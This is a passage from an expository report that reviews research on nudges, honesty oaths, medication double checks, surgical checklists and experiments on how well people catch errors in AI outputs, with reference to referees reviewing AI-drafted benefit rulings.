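A more direct way to avoid publication bias is to obtain every trial that an organisation has run. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, did this with two large US *nudge units*, teams that use behavioural science to improve government services. In a typical trial, an agency sent some people a simpler or more personal letter, for example to encourage members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with nudge trials from academic journals. The table combines their results with details from the working-paper version, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), *RCTs to Scale*:

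| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Participants | about 505,000 | over 23 million |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average take-up without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |

The median academic trial had enough participants to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points, which is about the precision of the invented savings trial above. The median nudge unit trial could reliably detect an effect of 0.8 points. The working paper estimates that a trial without a significant result had only about a one in ten chance of being published. Adjusting for this lowers the estimated average effect in the academic trials to 3.2 points, with considerable uncertainty.

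The 2020 version concluded that publication bias and small samples could account for the whole gap between the two groups. The published version attributes about 70 per cent of the gap to these two factors and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For instance, academic researchers more often approached people in person, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails. Academic involvement did not explain the gap, since government trials that involved academics had an average effect of only 1.0 point.

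Data Colada found faults in the academic group too. The three largest effects came from a Swedish supermarket where an assistant spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) explains that the researchers compared these shoppers' purchases with the previous week's sales rather than with those of a randomly chosen control group. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the 37 largest academic effects and dropped the faulty studies, which reduced the average from 8.7 to 6.4 points, still more than four times the effect in the government trials.

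A 1.4-point gain can be worthwhile when changing a letter costs almost nothing. The figure is also an average over every nudge the units tried, and an agency could keep only the most successful one.

### Defaults, reminders and information

The government average leaves out defaults. A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, so it can work even on someone who pays no attention. A reminder can change what a person does only if they notice it, and information only if they understand it.

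Mertens and colleagues found an average d of 0.62 for defaults before any correction, the largest for any technique. Maier and colleagues did not correct the estimate for defaults separately, but they did correct the estimates for three broader categories. They found evidence against any average effect for information and for the category that includes reminders. The category that includes defaults had a corrected average of 0.12, with an interval from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. Szaszi and colleagues name defaults as an exception to their general pessimism.

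The 2023 meta-analysis *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* grouped interventions by the mental process they act on. Interventions that changed how much effort a choice took had an average effect size (d) of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for those that acted on attention and 0.19 for memory. These averages are not corrected for publication bias, but the ranking fits the idea that making an action easier works better than pointing it out.

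Even defaults vary in how much they change behaviour. Mertens and colleagues cite a comparison of European countries in which organ-donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law registered people automatically, though the countries may also have differed in other ways. Data Colada describes an experiment in which 39 per cent of economists paid a carbon-offset fee for their conference travel when they had to opt in, and 44 per cent when they had to opt out to avoid it.

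On a review screen, a default can determine what happens to a draft if the referee does nothing, but it applies equally to correct and wrong drafts. If the screen returned every draft for correction unless the referee approved it, both the catch rate and the false override rate would probably rise, as they do when a referee becomes more suspicious. A more promising default would open the relevant part of the transcript beside each finding. The referee would still have to read the evidence but would not have to look for it.

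### From one setting to another

In a review of how far choice-architecture findings generalise, Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues write that no single intervention can produce the same outcome in every situation. They argue that trials should test why a nudge works, not only whether it worked in one place. Someone who knows the mechanism can judge whether it is likely to operate in a new setting.

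Researchers labelled the vegetarian option "dish of the day" in student canteens in Denmark, France, Italy and the United Kingdom. According to Data Colada, 11 per cent of the Danish students chose it with the label and 15 per cent without. Across the four countries, the label seemed to help slightly, with 15.5 per cent choosing the dish with it and 12.7 per cent without. But there were only 362 students, and the researchers assigned a few time slots, rather than individual students, to each condition. The difference between Denmark and the rest could easily be chance.

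A national experiment in schools gives a clearer case, although it tested a short online lesson, which is not strictly a nudge. The lesson taught students that ability can grow. Conti and colleagues report that it raised lower-achieving students' grades, but that the effect depended on the school's norms. If the same holds for review, a message that makes referees more careful where colleagues take checking seriously may do nothing in an office that rewards speed.

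A *megastudy* tests many interventions at once on the same population and with the same outcome, which makes it easier to compare nudges fairly. A nudge that works best in one population still needs to be tested in another.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for such trials. DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the average effects in their two groups of trials. The median forecast for the nudge units was 4 points, almost three times the true figure of 1.4. People who worked on nudges in practice came much closer, with a median of 1.95. The other forecasters may have relied too heavily on published studies. All of them were predicting an average over many trials, which is probably easier than predicting the effect of one nudge in one office.

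### What carries over to reviewing AI outputs

Most of these trials nudged people towards a single desirable option, such as enrolling in a savings plan or choosing the vegetarian dish, and a nudge succeeded if more people chose that option. A referee has no option that is right for every draft, so these take-up figures cannot show whether a nudge would help referees tell wrong drafts from correct ones.

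Review also has to succeed again with every draft. Conti and colleagues expect nudges to work better for behaviour that lasts after a single decision, such as enrolling in a plan, than for behaviour that a person must keep repeating, such as taking medicine every day. They call this distinction untested. In the synthesis they describe, average effects were larger for environmental and food choices than for health, where people often have to repeat the behaviour, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Repeated nudges can have lasting effects. After US households stopped receiving letters that compared their energy use with their neighbours', the savings faded by only 10 to 20 per cent a year.

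The government trials are still a useful warning that effects may be small. Suppose a nudge raised the referees' catch rate by 1.4 points, from 60 to 61.4 per cent. In 1,000 drafts of which 50 were wrong, they would catch 0.7 more errors on average. A rise of 0.1 points in the false override rate would more than cancel that gain. If false overrides did not rise, an agency that issued 100,000 rulings a year with the same share of wrong drafts would prevent about 70 wrong rulings, which could easily justify the cost of an on-screen message.

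A trial would need about 19,000 wrong drafts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such a gain, even if every draft counted as an independent observation. If 5 per cent of drafts are wrong, that means about 380,000 drafts per group. Seeding the drafts with errors would reduce the total, but making errors more common might change how carefully the referees look for them.

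## Signatures, double checks and checklists before AI

An agency that wants its referees to check AI drafts more carefully could require a signed declaration, a check by a second person or a completed checklist. Tax offices and hospitals used these procedures long before AI, and researchers have tested all three.

### Where to sign

Most forms ask for a signature at the end. In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues proposed that signing at the top would work better, because it would remind people of honesty before they could lie. They reported three experiments in PNAS. In two, a total of 161 students reported their earnings from a puzzle task and their travel expenses on a mock tax form, and were paid accordingly. Fewer of those who signed first overclaimed. In the third, 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their odometer readings. Those who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400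 miles (10 per cent) more than those who signed at the bottom. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, so the researchers took the higher figure as a sign of honesty. Governments in several countries worked to put the idea into practice.

The five original authors later helped retest whether signing at the beginning reduces dishonesty. Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, reported six new studies with 5,794 people. One repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 participants instead of 101. The effect on reported performance fell from a large d of −1.05 in the original to −0.04 in the repeat, where a negative value means that people who signed first cheated less. The other five studies gave values between −0.05 and 0.11, whether people typed or wrote by hand and whatever task they did.

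Kristal and colleagues also posted the insurance data online. They had noticed that the two groups of customers differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, and suspected that the randomisation had failed. Anonymous researchers who downloaded the file found patterns suggesting that the data were fabricated, and published their findings with Data Colada. Between the two odometer readings, as many cars had covered 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had covered more than 50,000. This is what a random number generator would produce, not how real drivers behave. The later readings also showed no rounding, although people tend to round large numbers when they write them down. Half of the earlier readings looked like copies of the other half with a small random number added.

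Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not establish who. PNAS published *Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* in September 2021. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, the notice cited Data Colada's evidence.

These failures concern where people sign, and Kristal and colleagues make no claim about whether signing is better than not signing. In a small experiment in *Collective Honesty* that compared the two, two of 20 people who signed at the top of a form over-reported their results, compared with nine of 23 who signed nothing. The difference would not have been statistically significant if one more signer had over-reported.

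### What an oath can do

A much larger trial, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers assigned people at random to one of the oaths or to no oath. Participants earned money in an online sorting game and then reported their income, on which they paid a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. The researchers knew the true income, so they could calculate what share of it each person declared. The journal version (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) gives the same main results.

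The plainest oath read "I hereby declare that I will provide honest information in this study." Most of the others put a sentence in front of it or changed a few words. The table shows some of them:

| What the oath added or changed | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain oath | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% |
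| "I understand that misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Dishonest reporting takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| "I understand that it is my responsibility to report honestly" | 86.2% | 24.4% |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| "To earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths raised the declared share by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact behaviour at stake, while appeals to honour, character or trust had little effect. Using a statistical model, Zickfeld and colleagues estimate the best oath's effect at 8.5 points, slightly more than the difference between the raw averages. The best of 21 oaths probably also benefited from some luck, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 7.4 points.

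None of the 20 elaborated oaths was significantly better than the plain one once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, so the trial doesn't establish that an oath should be specific. It is stronger evidence that an oath can help than that one wording works better than another. The 34 collaborating scientists who made forecasts predicted the ranking of the oaths hardly better than chance.

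On average, people who retyped the oath declared 86.7 per cent of their income, little more than the 85.8 per cent declared by those who ticked a box. Retyping made a clear difference for two oaths, however. One of them, the responsibility oath, raised the declared share by 8.6 points when people retyped it and by 0.6 points when they ticked a box. An oath taken just before the report worked slightly better than one taken before the sorting task.

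Other evidence suggests that the benefit is real but small. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects that found an average d of 0.27, which fell to as little as 0.14 after correction for publication bias. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers seven preregistered studies, also reports a small effect.

Referees face a different problem from the players in the tax game, who knew their income and only had to decide whether to tell the truth. A referee who swears that a ruling is correct may be unable to judge that, and is not lying if they have overlooked a mistake. Referees do know whether they opened the transcript and compared it with the draft, so a declaration about that would be closer to the tax game. It might discourage them from claiming a check they had skipped, but none of these trials tested this.

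### Two nurses and one dose

In many hospitals, two nurses must verify a medicine before a patient receives it. Suppose a doctor orders 5 millilitres of a drug and the first nurse misreads it as 50. If that nurse shows a colleague the syringe and asks, "50 millilitres, all right?", the colleague already has an answer in mind when reading the order. Researchers call this a *primed* check. In an *independent* check, the colleague reads the order and works out the dose alone before comparing answers. A reviewer who reads an AI draft before looking at the evidence is doing a primed check.

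*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies on whether having a second nurse check medication reduces errors, and rated only three as good. Two of those three measured the link between double checks and errors, and one of the two found significantly fewer errors with a double check. No study measured harm to patients.

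The largest trial in the review took place on three Australian wards for older patients and covered 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The researchers alternated the two procedures on two of the wards, which makes the comparison fairer, but they relied on voluntary incident reports for some types of error. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that the researchers doubted such a small difference mattered clinically.

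In another trial, with 5,238 insulin injections, the apparent benefit of double checking was no longer statistically significant after the analysis accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections. The trial also counted errors differently in each group, using nurses' own anonymous reports for the double-check group and patient records for the other. If nurses failed to report some errors, double checking would have looked better than it was.

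In a third trial, researchers gave 43 pairs of nurses a simulated patient and seeded two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug. With a single check, 9 per cent caught the wrong dose, and with a double check, 33 per cent did. For the wrong drug, the catch rate rose from 54 to 100 per cent. These differences are large, but the sample was so small that the one for the wrong dose could be due to chance. The two groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the rules require. Nurses found both errors more often when they checked independently than when a colleague had primed them.

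Outside the laboratory, independent checks seem to be rare. For Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then looked for errors by comparing the observers' notes with the medical records. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

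| Type of check where the hospital required two nurses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

For these doses, double checking was not significantly associated with errors. The odds ratio was 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean no difference, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The observers saw only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well such checks work.

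For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for about a quarter. Errors were less common when they asked (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Perhaps nurses who chose to check paid more attention, or asked for help when something looked odd. But more careful nurses, who would have made fewer errors anyway, may also have asked more often. An observational study cannot easily separate these explanations.

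Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If the Australian wards had needed the same time, they would have spent about 124 hours on checks per error prevented. Koyama and colleagues estimate that only 1 to 4 per cent of such errors harm a patient. At that rate, preventing one harmful error would take at least 3,100 hours. This is a rough estimate because it combines figures from two hospitals decades apart and assumes that double checks stop serious and trivial errors equally well. The check might still be worth the time for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

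The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) takes roughly this position. Its reply to the review, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, accepts that good studies are scarce but recommends using independent checks judiciously.

### How double checks fail

Some second checks fail because people don't carry them out properly. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check items, and fewer than half checked the dosage.

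In other cases, people do the check and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that staff made before the double check and could have stopped at that point. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the incorrect step together and did not recognise that it was wrong, so more reminders to do the check would not have helped.

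When two nurses check, each may rely on the other to find a mistake, and a junior nurse may hesitate to correct a senior one. Koyama and colleagues note that researchers saw this deference in the simulated trial with planted errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of an available colleague among the obstacles. Nurses also skip the check when they see little risk.

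Another option is to give part of the check to a machine. In a study of 12 rural US hospitals, described by Koyama and colleagues, 9 of 10 errors reached the patient where nurses double-checked, 16 of 23 where one nurse checked and 4 of 12 where nurses scanned bar codes. The numbers are too small to rank the methods. Deference to a senior colleague can't affect a scanner's result, though nurses sometimes find ways around scanning.

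### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through at three moments: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Several people are meant to confirm particular facts and actions while they can still correct a mistake.

Alex Haynes and colleagues published the best-known test of the surgical checklist in 2009. *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel* describes a prospective pilot study at eight hospitals in eight cities, chosen to represent a range of economic circumstances. The researchers compared patients before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. *Surgical checklists* reports that deaths fell by 47 per cent and complications by 36 per cent.

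The Canadian province of Ontario later required its hospitals to use a surgical checklist, and David Urbach and colleagues published a before-and-after study of the results in 2014. Deaths fell by only 8.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant, as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports. That paper and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* also give figures from other countries:

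| Where hospitals introduced a checklist | Relative change in deaths |
|---|---|
| Eight hospitals in eight cities (Haynes and colleagues) | −47% |
| Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) | −8.5%, not significant |
| Scotland | −36.6% |
| Australia | −23.3% |
| Italy | −27% within 90 days, no difference within 30 days |

Chance may explain part of the gap between the pilot and Ontario. In rich countries, about 0.4 to 0.8 per cent of patients die after surgery. At a death rate of 0.8 per cent, a study needs about 6,800 patients in each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 47 per cent fall in the death rate, and about 258,000 in each period to detect an 8.5 per cent fall. The Ontario result therefore does not show that the checklist was useless there, but a benefit as large as the pilot's should have been easy to see across a whole province.

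Both studies also compared results before and after the checklist was introduced, without a comparison group, so they cannot show how much of any fall in deaths the checklist caused. Hospitals improve for many reasons, and staff who know that researchers are counting deaths may take more care in general. Because both studies share this design, it alone cannot explain why their results differ so much.

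In the Scottish study, deaths among surgical patients had been falling by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist. They fell by 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing it and by 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. However, the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and other parts of it may also have helped surgical patients.

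The pilot hospitals may also have had more to gain, since a team that already does everything on the list gains little from reading it aloud. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, lists before-and-after results by country. In the Philippines, complications fell from 21.4 to 5.5 per cent, almost entirely because of fewer wound infections. In England, they fell from 12.4 to 8.0 per cent, and the fall in deaths from 2.1 to 1.7 per cent was not significant.

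The explanation most relevant to AI review is that some teams use the checklist while others only fill in the form. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* cites earlier studies in which teams knew about the checklist but often left it incomplete. The most common barrier was resistance from individual team members, particularly senior doctors. Governments cannot easily make surgeons stop and listen by ordering hospitals to adopt a checklist.

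Berry, Edmondson and colleagues argue that the surgical checklist works only if surgical teams change how they behave. In *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, they describe a voluntary twelve-part programme from researchers and South Carolina's hospital association, in which each hospital formed a leadership team of clinicians and executives.

It would be hard to tell whether checklists save lives by comparing operations with complete and incomplete checklists. Teams may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is more likely to die anyway, and this would make completing the checklist look more effective than it is. A survey of 45,591 patients in 28 European countries, included in the review of 25 studies, found no clear relationship between patterns of checklist use and death rates in individual countries.

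### When a check becomes a formality

None of these hospital studies randomly assigned staff to a thorough or a perfunctory version of the same check, so any explanation of why some checks help and others become formalities is partly conjecture.

The most plausible difference is whether the second person has to reach an answer before hearing the first person's. The simulated trial supports this, and it would explain why a hospital where nearly every check was primed saw no clear benefit. But the simulation was small, and the nurses were not randomly assigned to independent or primed checks. For AI review, this explanation favours cognitive forcing, in which referees record their own ruling before they see the draft, although they may still miss some of what the AI misses.

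Asking reviewers to confirm something specific may also help. The most successful oath mentioned the report that people were about to make, and surgical teams use their checklist to confirm particular steps at particular moments. A referee could similarly confirm that each finding matches a passage in the transcript, which is harder to do absent-mindedly than approving the whole ruling. The evidence for this is weaker, since the specific oath did not clearly beat the plain one and no hospital study here isolated the effect of a checklist's wording.

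Authority and time probably matter as well. A junior nurse who notices a wrong dose has to contradict a senior colleague, and a second check that takes six minutes leaves less time for other patients. A referee would face similar pressures if they had five minutes for a ruling and a manager who expected them to agree with the AI. However, evidence from nurses and surgeons cannot show how strong those pressures would be in a benefits office.

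A record that someone completed a check reveals little about its quality. At the hospital Westbrook and colleagues studied, nurses followed the double-checking rule for more than nine in ten of the doses it covered. Only one check in a hundred was independent, and discovering that required observers on the wards.

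## Experiments on how often reviewers catch AI errors

In most experiments on AI review, researchers plant the errors themselves, so they know exactly which outputs are wrong. They don't have to estimate how many errors people missed, as researchers do when a second nurse checks for mistakes on a hospital ward. They can then observe how people handle wrong outputs without a warning, a request to justify their decisions or a redesigned screen.

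### Easy errors and hard ones

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific, on a task similar to ordinary office checking. Each participant saw ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, such as the company's emissions from purchased electricity in 2020, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on such tables. They scored only the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

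The catch rate depended heavily on the type of error. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors in which the figure itself was garbled, for example by two swapped digits. They caught about 77 per cent when the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or a different category of emissions. They caught only 31 per cent when they had to apply one of the task's rules to spot the error, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. If the four scored errors were one of each kind, the overall catch rate was about two in three.

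Participants also made mistakes when the figure was correct. For one company, BlackBerry, only 21 per cent of participants accepted the correct figure, a false override rate of 79 per cent for that table. To recognise it as correct, they needed to know that companies can count emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, which few people outside the field know.

A single catch rate is therefore of little use unless it is reported with the mix of errors behind it. Nevada's referees might catch nearly every wrong date in a draft and still miss most of the drafts that apply the wrong legal test. As language models make fewer obvious mistakes, errors like the wrong legal test may make up a growing share of those that remain, and the catch rate would then fall even if the referees worked as carefully as before.

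Beck and colleagues also checked whether people slow down when something is wrong. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one, so a manager could not have told from the time stamps which errors they had noticed. Asking reviewers whether they noticed errors is not much more informative. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 81.6 per cent of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, but someone who noticed one error and missed ten would have given the same answer.

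### Effort, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues randomly varied three features of the task. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether early impressions of the AI would last. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they were among the most accurate tenth. Some participants also had to type in the correct figure when they called one wrong.

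The early impressions and the bonus made no clear difference. Perhaps the participants were already doing their best, or a one-in-ten chance of £0.75 was not worth extra effort.

Requiring people to type a correction led them to reject fewer figures than people who only had to flag an error. The abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), reports that they accepted more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for those who only flagged errors. Once the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the participants, the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

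In signal detection terms, the extra typing seems to have raised people's threshold for rejecting a figure without much changing how well they could tell wrong figures from correct ones. Many review screens also make rejecting a draft more work than approving it, since approval takes one click and rejection means rewriting the draft. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the outputs and a second group correct those the first flags.

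Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors. They also rejected more correct figures, but were more accurate overall.

However, an agency should hesitate before staffing its review step with sceptics. More than half of the scored figures in this experiment were wrong, which favours reviewers inclined to reject outputs. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a sceptic catches 75 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 25 per cent of correct figures, while an enthusiast catches 60 per cent and wrongly rejects 15 per cent. If four figures in seven are wrong, the sceptic judges 75 per cent of all figures correctly and the enthusiast 71 per cent. If only one in 20 is wrong, the sceptic still judges 75 per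 cent correctly, but the enthusiast judges 84 per cent correctly. This example assumes fixed rates, though a sceptic might reject fewer outputs after finding that most are correct. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their results.

### Physicians with flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians, who, unlike crowdworkers checking emissions figures, had professional training and a licence they could lose. They had also completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, as well as the usual reference material.

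Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. Three physicians who did not know each participant's group then scored the answers, giving credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, it was 18.3 points.

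These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the loss among those who did consult it was about 40 points on the affected cases. These estimates are rough and come from a sample of 44, but they show that an average can understate the effect of a wrong recommendation on the person who reads it.

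The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done unaided. It also had no untrained group, and so leaves open whether the course helped. (The same team has since tested a nudge intended to reduce the effect.)

An older experiment suggests that experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested grades supposedly from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 and 46 per cent. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez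 (2026) treats simulated readings like these as a reason for further research, not as proof of harm in practice.

### Is it the AI or the wrong answer?

Qazi and colleagues attribute their result to automation bias. Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A physician who reads a mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also follow it. The trial had no group that received the same errors from a person, so participants could have been swayed by seeing a plausible answer rather than by trusting AI too much. In the double-checking simulation, the nurses who were primed with a colleague's dose seem to have been swayed in this way without any AI.

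Separating the two explanations requires keeping the error fixed and changing only its source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student exercise with five answers, a list stating which answers were correct, and a grade of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the grade to either a human colleague or an AI grading system. For half of the teachers, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the work deserved a 2 and the 5 was lenient.

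The teachers then gave their own grade. Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between that grade and the fair one, which they called the *grading fairness gap*. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3.

| Wrong grade | Average gap, labelled human | Average gap, labelled AI | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
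| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

For harsh grades, the gap is 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' subject, location, experience and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by only about 14 per cent.

For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference. The confidence interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, but when the researchers analysed both kinds of error together, the label's effect differed significantly between them. Whichever label they saw, the teachers ended up further from the correct grade on lenient grades than on harsh ones, perhaps because few teachers like to give a 2.

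The experiment partly supports and partly contradicts Zwaan and colleagues' objection. Teachers who saw a wrong grade from a supposed colleague still ended up 1.4 points away from the fair grade, even though they had a list showing which answers were correct, so most of the gap under the AI label would have been there under the human label too. But the same wrong grade, at least when it was harsh, moved teachers further from the fair grade when they thought it came from an AI, so the source of an error can matter as well. It is uncertain how much of the 1.4 points comes from the wrong grade itself, because no group of teachers marked the exercise without seeing a grade.

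If most of the problem comes from seeing any answer first, teaching Nevada's referees about the failings of language models would address only the smaller part. It would also be unfair to compare AI drafts with perfect ones, because a junior colleague's draft could mislead a referee in much the same way. The agency would need to know whether AI or junior colleagues make more errors.

It is less clear why teachers deferred more to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues asked them to rate the grader, and attribute about 73 per cent of the effect to its perceived ability. Yet in both scenarios the teachers rated the supposed human colleague as more able than the AI, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

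The effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities, and those who felt confident with technology. It was close to zero among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues warn that the estimates for some of these groups overlap. Still, the results don't support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology are better at reviewing it.

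### Too little trust

In all the experiments described so far, people could do well by doubting the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied a system that deserved considerable trust. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from past patients. Depending on the experimental condition, radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers planted no errors and compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

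The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their assessments on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. Seeing the AI's estimates improved their assessments when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made the assessments of confident radiologists worse. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make them more accurate.

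Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence by the rules of probability, and they identify two departures from this ideal. One is *automation neglect*, or giving the AI's estimate too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias as they define it. On its own, this mistake would only reduce the AI's benefit, because even an underweighted estimate adds information.

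The other mistake, which explains how good advice can do harm, was that radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a disease has a 50 per cent chance of being present before anyone looks at the X-ray, and a shadow on the image raises that to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist sees the shadow and estimates 80 per cent. The AI also reports 80 per cent, based only on the same shadow. The right answer is still 80 per cent, but a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to get 16 to 1, or 94 per cent.

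Reviewing a draft ruling carries a similar risk. A referee may feel reassured that the AI drew the same conclusion from the transcript as they did, even though an omission in the transcript misled them both.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best arrangement would assign most of the X-rays to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. It would assign many more to radiologists with AI assistance if they could learn to combine the AI's evidence with their own correctly.

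*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which access to a language model also made no significant difference to doctors' scores. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Those who could use the model had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those with conventional resources only. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the group without it. The physicians may have under-relied on the model by rejecting correct suggestions, or they may have asked it poor questions, since they had to write their own.

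People trust AI too much in some experiments and too little in others, and the same person can do both. Someone who cannot tell when the AI is right will follow some of its wrong answers and reject some of its correct ones. Which mistake a researcher finds depends partly on how often the AI is right in the experiment. When it is usually right, people have more chances to reject a correct answer than to follow a wrong one. This fits the results from the ten datasets on lesions, deepfakes and headlines, in which people kept their first judgment too often.

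### People and AI together

Whether a person should review an AI's work at all depends on how the two perform together compared with each alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that allow this comparison. The experiments produced 370 results on tasks ranging from classifying images to predicting house prices.

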